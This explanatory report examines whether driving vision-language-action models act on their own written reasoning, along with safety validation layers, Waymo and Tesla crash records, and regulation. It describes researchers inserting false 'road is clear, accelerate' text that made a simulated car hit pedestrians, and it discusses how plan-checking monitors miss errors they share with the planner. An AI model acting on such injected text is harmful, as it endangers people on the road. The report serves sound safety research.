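In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in the CARLA simulator on the VLAs ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They first checked their method by removing each model's own text and putting it back, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

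On an empty city street, inserting text about a pedestrian shortened the distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres. Text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These effects built up during driving. When the text about a car was inserted at every step, the self-driving car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it would have without the text.

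ORION's path also responded to text, but apparently not to its meaning. The researchers took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, and text about accelerating made the car brake more.

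Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the same three models and AutoVLA. They deleted the text, replaced it with a string of full stops, rewrote its decision (so that "nudge left" became "nudge right"), or substituted a decision from another scene. Any rewording can shift a path slightly, so they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If *d* is the average distance between the new path and the model's original one, the effect of an edit is

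$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

The table gives these effects in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Full stops | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
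| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of ordinary text mattered more than the decision it contained. For Alpamayo 1.5, the decision mattered more, which fits Uber's results. Manalu and colleagues still call the link between stated reasoning and driving weak, because changing a decision had at most 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a demanding comparison. The same change to the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, which could be enough to turn a safe pass of the cyclist into a collision.

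### Agreement without cause

In Uber's tests, ORION's stated intentions about speed matched its planned speeds 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's rate fell to 13 per cent when it was approaching a stopped car. But nonsense text slowed ORION as effectively as a sensible sentence did, so its higher agreement is not a good reason to trust its explanations more. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and path agree because both respond to the same images. Alpamayo's low scores have a fairly harmless cause, as it tended to brake early and then kept writing that it should slow down when it was already crawling.

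Manalu and colleagues found a similar split when they checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Yet rewriting the decision had moved Alpamayo's path much further than AutoVLA's. AutoVLA receives a route instruction, which can make its text and path agree by influencing each separately. The test may also be unfair to Alpamayo, which often writes about small movements within a lane. If the road bends to the right, a car that moves slightly left around a parked van will still end up well to the right of where it started.

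### When the text is wrong

A model that acts on its text also acts on errors in that text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. Even with the text, it always stopped for another car that filled the lane.

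The model's own mistakes had similar effects. On an empty residential street, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck, and failed to finish in four trials. When the researchers replaced this text with text about accelerating, the model finished every time.

These effects would probably be smaller on real roads. NVIDIA trained the model on real video, so CARLA's artificial images may have given it weaker evidence to weigh against the text. Even so, the dilemma remains. ORION largely ignores what its text means, so errors in its reasoning affect its driving less, but the text is also a poor explanation of that driving. A developer who wants the text to matter needs a way to catch false statements before they reach the action head.

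### Driving without pictures

A VLA might also ignore its cameras. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests for this in models that answer questions about driving. It has 20,498 questions and 17 settings, including clean images, damaged images and no images. A model that answers just as plausibly without the images must be relying on the wording of the question and on general knowledge. It might write that a cyclist is about to pull out, whether or not there is one, because cyclists near parked vans often do.

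He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, did the equivalent test on planned paths using Impromptu-VLA, a three-billion-parameter model. The model normally receives one forward-facing image and a text prompt giving the car's motion over the past three seconds. They replaced the image with random noise, omitted it, or removed most of its detail. They measured the open-loop error on nuScenes and a closed-loop safety score in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages likely collisions.

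| Camera image | nuScenes error, metres | NeuroNCAP score | Scenarios with a collision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| None | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| 90 per cent downsampling | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |

Removing the image raised the open-loop error by about two centimetres, or 7 per cent, and lowered the closed-loop score by 15 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision. That makes sense, because the car's past motion predicts most of a nuScenes path but can't reveal an obstacle that the simulator puts in the way. In one scenario with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the image and carried on without it.

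The closed-loop result is less clear than the percentages suggest. The model collided in more than three quarters of the scenarios even with normal images, so its driving could not get much worse. Rearranging large blocks of the image features raised the score by 8 per cent. He and colleagues think the confusion may have made the car more cautious, but differences of this size could also be partly due to chance. The model drove worse with the coarse images than with none, perhaps because they misled it.

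Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, varied the training as well as the test. They gave GPT-4.1 the true positions of nearby objects and the human driver's path for 50,000 moments from nuPlan, and had it write reasoning for each. They then trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with different inputs. The scores are for three-second plans, out of 100.

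| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, but no data on the car's motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| All inputs, with a contradictory decision inserted at test time | 92.39 | 92.17 |

Neither the stated reasoning nor the camera images made any noticeable difference to the driving. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the model plans mostly by extrapolating the car's motion.

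The blind version scored 92 without camera images, so the test can hardly measure the value of those images or of reasoning about the road. Even in closed loop, the other road users only repeated their recorded movements. The collapse without motion data is unsurprising, because that data includes the car's speed, which is hard to tell from a picture.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right, but did not change the images. In every case they inspected, the model reasoned correctly from the images, for example in favour of a left turn, but then followed the false history and planned a path the other way.

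Text can therefore depend on the images even when the path doesn't. Manalu and colleagues found more evidence of this when they used image-editing software to erase objects mentioned in the models' text, such as a stopped truck, and ran Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA again. The new text no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the new path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

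### Opposite instructions in the same scene

If language controls a VLA, changing a passenger's request should change the route. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts a model twice from the same scene with opposite instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight on", when both are safe and possible. A car that turns left regardless of the instruction will follow half of the individual instructions but never both in a pair.

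Six vision-language-action models (VLAs) drove in the CARLA simulator under 64 pairs of opposite instructions, with each pair given in three wordings. LMDrive carried out the most individual instructions, 12.2 per cent, but never both in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each carried out about 8 per cent of individual instructions and completed both in about 1 per cent of pairs. Overall, when a model carried out one instruction, it failed the opposite one 93.2 per cent of the time.

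That last figure looks worse than it is. If a model responded to every instruction but drove so poorly that it succeeded only 8 per cent of the time, at random, then after succeeding on one instruction it would still fail on the opposite one 92 per cent of the time. The CARLA results therefore can't distinguish ignoring instructions from driving poorly on unfamiliar maps.

Two other results are harder to dismiss. When You et al. ran Alpamayo 1.5 in reconstructions of real streets, it never crashed or left the road, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. On 441 pairs built from Waymo's collection of rare scenes, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average, but reversing the instruction moved four models' planned paths by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

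### Binding the path to the decision

One remedy is to reward a model in training when its text and its path agree, as NVIDIA describes for Alpamayo-R1. This training can make the path follow the text, but it can also make the text fit the path, so a higher rate of agreement doesn't show which has happened.

The intervention tests offer some evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the causal link between stated reasoning and driving. In Uber's tests, inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, three to five times as strongly as the public version of Alpamayo-R1, which was not. Manalu and colleagues treat this training as the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen, Guo and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, either of which could have contributed.

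*Commit2Drive* builds the link between stated reasoning and driving into the model. The language model outputs one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as slowing to 5 metres a second behind a cyclist. The system then looks up a learned code for that decision and passes it to the path planner.

The planner could still infer the usual speed from the images without using the code. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues changed the speeds along each recorded path to fit each of the other three decisions, rejecting any version that would cause a collision. A single scene then has several correct plans, and only the decision determines which one the planner should produce. Without these extra examples, the share of frames in which the plan did not match the decision rose from 2 to 25 per cent.

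They measure that disagreement as

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(a_t)\neq d_t\right]$$

where *d*<sub>t</sub> is the decision at frame *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the planned trajectory, and Φ is a fixed rule that sorts trajectories into the four types. The bracketed term counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Commit2Drive's plans disagreed with its decisions in 1.8 per cent of frames, compared with 83.5 per cent for MindDrive.

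A low rate of disagreement could still be a coincidence like ORION's, so the more important test is the one in which Zhang and colleagues forced the model to make a different decision. Commit2Drive's planned speed followed the new decision in at least 99 per cent of frames, and MindDrive's in 27 to 30 per cent. The Commit2Drive result is good evidence that the model's decision controls its planned speed. It doesn't show that the model's written reasons produced the decision, and the method doesn't cover steering.

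The car's movement still differed from the stated decision in 52 per cent of frames, because the car keeps replacing its plan before finishing it. When MindDrive's decision and path conflicted on recorded drives, the decision was wrong 71 per cent of the time and the path 13 per cent, so forcing the path to match the decision would often have made the driving worse. Commit2Drive, which also had better decision labels, scored 78.5 on Bench2Drive. MindDrive scored 73.2 when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same computer and 78.0 in its developers' test.

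### Driving with fewer words

If stated reasoning often has little influence on the driving, developers may be better off without it. Rawal and colleagues trained NoRD with no reasoning at any stage, but its early results suggested that reasoning helps. After imitation learning, it scored 76.7 on NAVSIM, more than 12 points below VLAs that reason, and the usual form of reinforcement learning added only half a point.

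They traced the problem to a step in the arithmetic. The usual method divides each plan's advantage by the spread of scores in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

Suppose two plans for an easy scene score 0.90 and 0.92, while two for a hard scene score 0 and 1 because the first hits a cyclist. The division turns both pairs of advantages into −1 and 1, so a trivial improvement counts as much as avoiding the collision. Without the division, the hard scene counts 50 times as much. Dropping the division raised NoRD's score to 85.6.

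AutoVLA, which does reason, scored higher than NoRD in its developers' test, at 89.1, but it had more training data and used 12 images at a time instead of NoRD's three. On Waymo's rare scenes, NoRD scored higher, with 7.71 against AutoVLA's 7.56. The comparison shows that a VLA can drive fairly well without reasoning, though Rawal and colleagues don't claim that reasoning can't help.

BLUE provides a cleaner comparison because the driving model stays the same. The model succeeded on 66.9 per cent of Bench2Drive routes when Ling and colleagues set it to write text in nearly every frame, 69.6 per cent when it wrote none, and 76.2 per cent when it wrote only in frames where a small added network predicted that text would help. The network selected 21 per cent of frames. When 20 per cent of frames were chosen at random instead, the model succeeded on only 70.0 per cent of routes, so the gain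 depended on when it wrote text.

Whether text helps seems to depend on the particular model at least as much as on the route. A rule that called for text on complicated routes reached only about 71 per cent, and so did a network trained to decide when to use text for a different VLA. In Fail2Drive, a test with crossing animals and fully blocked roads, BLUE succeeded on 59.0 per cent of the unfamiliar routes, the original SimLingo on 55.0 per cent, and BevAD, a camera-based planner trained without language, on 68.7 per cent.

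Supporters of reasoning can reply that its main value lies in training. Learning to explain why a driver slowed for a cyclist may teach the network to pay attention to cyclists, even if it later drives without writing anything. BLUE's results don't rule this out, because SimLingo learned from language data whether or not it writes during the test. Poutine's results support this view, since training on captions improved its plans but writing out reasoning at test time did not. DiMA's results also support it, because its planner kept much of its improvement after the language model was removed.

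Song and colleagues found no such benefit, as their model scored the same whether or not it was trained with reasoning. But their test could easily have missed a benefit, since a model without camera images did equally well on it. The reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up one of the main reasons for wanting a language model in the car, because a car that doesn't state its reasoning gives investigators no reasoning to check.

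## Proving that a system is safe enough

Human drivers kill people so rarely that it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that software is safer. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the American rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 60 per cent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death, so its passengers could take thousands of smooth rides without noticing the danger.

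### How many miles are enough

Suppose deaths happen independently, at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of none in *N* miles is then *e*<sup>−*λN*</sup>. The highest rate that would still give a fleet a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is

$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true death rate is below 3/*N* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring that limit down to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 294 million miles without a death.

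A car that is much safer than people could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of none. After one death, the upper limit rises to 4.74/*N*, and the fleet needs about 465 million miles to pass. These figures are rough, partly because the national rate includes rural roads where robotaxis seldom go.

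By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is close to the 294 million, but the cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In early 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died (Shaban, NBC Bay Area). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a second case, after the June cut-off, in which an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into the lane of a Waymo that had already slowed from 24 miles an hour to about 5. Police said nobody was at fault. Crash rates normally count every vehicle involved, regardless of fault, so such cases count for Waymo as they do for human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

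The rule of three also assumes that the same software drives all *N* miles, but developers keep releasing new versions. At 5 million miles a week (an invented figure), a fleet would need 59 weeks on unchanged software to reach 294 million. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes per release to analyse.

Developers therefore need a different argument for each new release. Waymo tests each release before deployment and justifies it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The road record then serves as a check on the approval process. If the process has approved many releases that turned out well, that is a reason to trust the next one, but a weaker reason if the next one differs greatly from the others, for example because a language model has taken over a job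 that a specialised network used to do.

Simulation can supply dangerous situations faster than road driving does. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that people cause, but software may make mistakes that no human would, and a set of human crashes doesn't include those.

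### What engineers can check in each design

If road miles can't prove that a new release is safe, evidence from inside the system becomes more valuable, and some designs provide more of it than others.

| Design | What engineers can check | What is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | Each part's output against the right answer | Whether parts that pass separately drive well together |
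| Specialised end-to-end network | The trajectory, and how it changes when the inputs change | What information produced the trajectory |
| Language model at the core | The same, plus any written reasoning | Whether the reasoning influenced the trajectory |
| Hybrid with readable intermediate outputs | The detected objects, road layout and trajectory | Whether the planner relied on the readable outputs |

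A single module is easy to test because engineers can use ordinary events as examples. They can show a perception module 100,000 cyclists and count how many it misses. If it misses none, the rule of three puts the true miss rate below 3 in 100,000, provided that the examples are independent. Frames that all come from one street wouldn't be independent. It is harder to work out what miss rate would be safe. Losing a cyclist for a tenth of a second may not matter, while losing her for two seconds could kill her, and a simple count treats both as misses.

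Engineers mostly have to judge a single end-to-end network by how it drives. They can still run experiments on it, as AutoE2E's developers did to find out why their network kept leaving the road. But those developers already knew about the failure, and it is much harder to find an input that will cause a new one.

A language model at the core adds written reasoning, but this is useful evidence only if it affects the trajectory. In several of the models researchers have tested, it has little effect. Models that can read text can also be misled by text placed in the scene. Any planner that starts from random noise can produce different plans for the same scene, so one good plan proves little. To show that it plans a dangerous pass less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 attempts without one, for that scene alone. They can avoid this repetition by fixing the random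 numbers, so that the planner produces the same plan each time.

Waymo's hybrid outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a readable form, which Waymo says lets the car check for errors while driving. If a cyclist is in the object list, engineers know that the encoder detected her. But the decoder also uses embeddings that engineers can't read, and it could still give her too little weight.

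How easy a driving system is to check depends more on whether it has readable outputs than on whether it contains a language model. Waymo argues that a network that goes straight from pixels to steering risks "black box failures". That is a fair criticism of a network with no readable outputs, but developers can add such outputs to nearly any design. UniAD and Qwen-Drive-1.0 both have them, though only Qwen-Drive-1.0 is built on a language model.

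### A second system that checks every plan

Developers can also check a driving network's output before the car acts on it, even if they don't fully understand the network. Waymo's validation layer, a separate AI-based system, checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

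Waymo hasn't published the rules, but a simple one shows how such a check could work. Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* behind a cyclist moving at speed *u*, both can brake at a rate *b*, and the car takes a time *T* to react. To be able to stop without hitting her if she brakes hard, the car needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = vT + \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2b}$$

For a car travelling at 12 metres per second behind a cyclist travelling at 5, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 10.9 metres. The layer would accept a plan that slows the car in time and reject one that holds its speed until it is 8 metres behind the cyclist. This check uses no information about how the driving network chose the plan, so it works equally well for a language model and a specialised network.

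However, the rule depends on perception to supply the cyclist's position. If perception has missed her, the nearest obstacle on the list is the van, 35 metres ahead, and the plan to keep going passes easily.

NVIDIA's software for production cars, which first appeared in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, goes further and runs a complete conventional driving stack beside the learned one. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator assesses whether the learned model can handle the situation with confidence, and hands control to the conventional stack if it can't. The conventional stack can supply a safe alternative as well as a veto, and if it has its own perception, it may detect a cyclist that the learned model has missed. But the evaluator also has to detect when the learned model is wrong, which is hardest when the model is confident.

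**Errors that both systems share.** The rate of dangerous plans that reach the road is

$$\text{rate of dangerous plans} \times P(\text{layer misses it} \mid \text{plan is dangerous})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driving model makes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles and the layer catches 99 per cent of them, so that one gets through every million miles. If a third of the dangerous plans come from a misreading of the scene that the layer shares, it catches none of those. Even if it still catches 99 per cent of the rest, one dangerous plan gets through about every 29,000 miles, and improving the layer's rules would hardly help.

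The system that plans the car's path and the layer that checks it should fail in different ways. A layer that takes its own lidar readings can reject a path through a solid object even if neither system can identify the object. Waymo describes its layer as independent, but the decoder that plans the path also supplies signals used to check that path, so the two systems may share some errors.

Different sensors don't help when the mistake is about what the scene means. The lane beside a burning van is physically clear, so a plan to drive past will pass a check on distances. A rule against passing stopped school buses works only if something has recognised the bus and its stop arm. To catch mistakes like these, the layer needs its own good understanding of the scene, which gives engineers a second complicated model to validate. Waymo says its layer uses "reasoning inspired by Generative AI",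 so it may do some of this, but the company hasn't published how often it catches such errors.

A safety layer can cause problems by rejecting good plans. A car that makes ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the layer wrongly rejects one good plan in a million, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, will have about 1,080 false alarms a day. Some would cause only a slight hesitation, but others could mean hard braking in front of a lorry. Developers have to weigh these false alarms against the crashes that a stricter layer would prevent.

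### Waymo's record

Waymo can't yet say much about deaths, but it has a great deal of evidence about injuries, which are far more common. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's driverless cars had up to June 2026 with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

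| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86 |
| Injury where vehicles met at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96 |
| Injury where one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48 |

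Luck can't explain differences this large. With three serious crashes observed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8. That is still 87 per cent below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right.

Most of the argument is therefore about the human benchmark. Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. National research suggests that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury and airbag comparisons this way, and the reductions there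 are at least as large.

The comparison with human drivers is still uneven, because Waymo can't adjust for time of day and the human average includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. A careful, sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Swiss Re's insurance study with Waymo, which covered 25 million miles, tried to allow for the age of the cars. Newer cars explain very little of the gap, since Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models and 92 per cent fewer than drivers overall.

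Empty cars are another possible source of bias because nobody inside them can get hurt, though they can still injure a cyclist. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo has a good answer, which is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injuries have.

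Waymo's methods have been peer-reviewed. Kusano and others published the comparison by crash type, which covered 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The latest figures use the same methods but haven't been peer-reviewed. Waymo also releases the underlying data so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers started with company reports of 736 crashes in which the automation was driving on a public road. They then removed the 78 per cent that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate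 of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Deciding what a reasonable person would report also takes some judgement. But IIHS worked separately from Waymo and found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, so it is hard to dismiss the advantage as a product of Waymo's own methods.

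### What is known about other companies

Tesla has published far less. In July 2026 the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if that meant no injury crashes at all, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 7.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's service began, is 3.25. Tesla's record was therefore compatible with an injury crash rate more than twice the human benchmark or well below it.

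*Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla reached that total by early September. Tesla is growing quickly, and for one week in October it drove more miles in Austin than Waymo, though *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), which reports these figures, adds that Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally.

Tesla's Cybercab, a vehicle built for driverless service, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver on board. Outsiders would need the Cybercab's mileage to calculate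 a crash rate, but US rules don't require companies to report it.

There is much more data on Tesla's supervised systems, but it reflects the combined performance of the software and a human who was supposed to be watching the road. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported crashes in July 2026 involving driver assistance, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that the federal records are also partly redacted, which makes it difficult to learn what went wrong.

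In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all run driverless taxis. They announce totals for rides or distance, but there is no public record of individual crashes like the American one, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates comparable to Waymo's. Pony.ai's rate would help test the views of its own Lou Tiancheng, who is among the clearest critics of driving with language models. Huawei's systems have driven billions of kilometres, but with human drivers supervising, so that record doesn't show how safe they would be on their own.

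### Separating the architecture from everything else

Waymo's record is not clear evidence that its hybrid design is better, because its cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and they operate only in areas the company has prepared for. Any of these could account for much of the difference between Waymo and a competitor.

Waymo's cars also get help from remote assistants. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a case in Austin in which an assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from a car that had stopped for a school bus. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The assistant's answer contributed to that mistake, while other answers presumably prevent mistakes. Either way, the answers affect the safety record but are not evidence about the driving network.

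Waymo's record also covers more than one architecture. Its 271.3 million miles include every driverless mile it has driven since the service began, and its software has changed a great deal in that time. Waymo hasn't published how many of those miles involved its current vision-language model.

The cleanest test would be to run two versions of the software in the same fleet, one with the language model and one without. If the versions have crash rates of *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, then each needs to drive about

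$$M = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If removing the language model doubled that rate, each version would need only about 35 million miles. But if the language model prevented just a tenth of injury crashes, so that one version had a rate of 0.67 and the other 0.60, each would need roughly 2 billion.

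Each version would also have to stay unchanged throughout the test, so testing on real roads could detect a large effect of the language model but probably not a small one. Small effects will mostly have to be measured in simulation and in tests of particular situations.

### What the rules require

Regulators face the same difficulty, and they have mostly responded by asking developers for an argument, with evidence, instead of a particular design.

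The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems is meant both for countries that approve vehicles before sale and for those that let manufacturers certify their own. It requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system and present a safety case. Assessors examine both, and the car must pass tests on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. Monitoring matters because no feasible test before release could cover hundreds of millions of miles.

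UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for safety cases. Suppose a developer claims that its car gives cyclists enough room. In the safety case, the developer has to break that claim into smaller ones, such as that the car detects cyclists in the dark, and support each with evidence. It also has to address reasons the claim might be false. The standard covers machine learning, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture or set a maximum crash rate.

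US federal regulation relies more on oversight after release. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving automated systems, investigates possible defects and can require recalls. States may add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

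None of these rules bans or requires language models. But a safety case is easier to write for a system with readable intermediate outputs, because the developer can support the claim about detecting cyclists by testing detection directly. The developer of a single opaque network needs evidence from the car's driving as a whole, which takes many more tests. This favours modular and hybrid designs, and any language-model or specialised system whose developers add similar outputs.

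American rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. If every company had to report driverless miles for each major software version, regulators could at least notice when cars running a new release, whatever its design, crashed more often than cars running the previous one.
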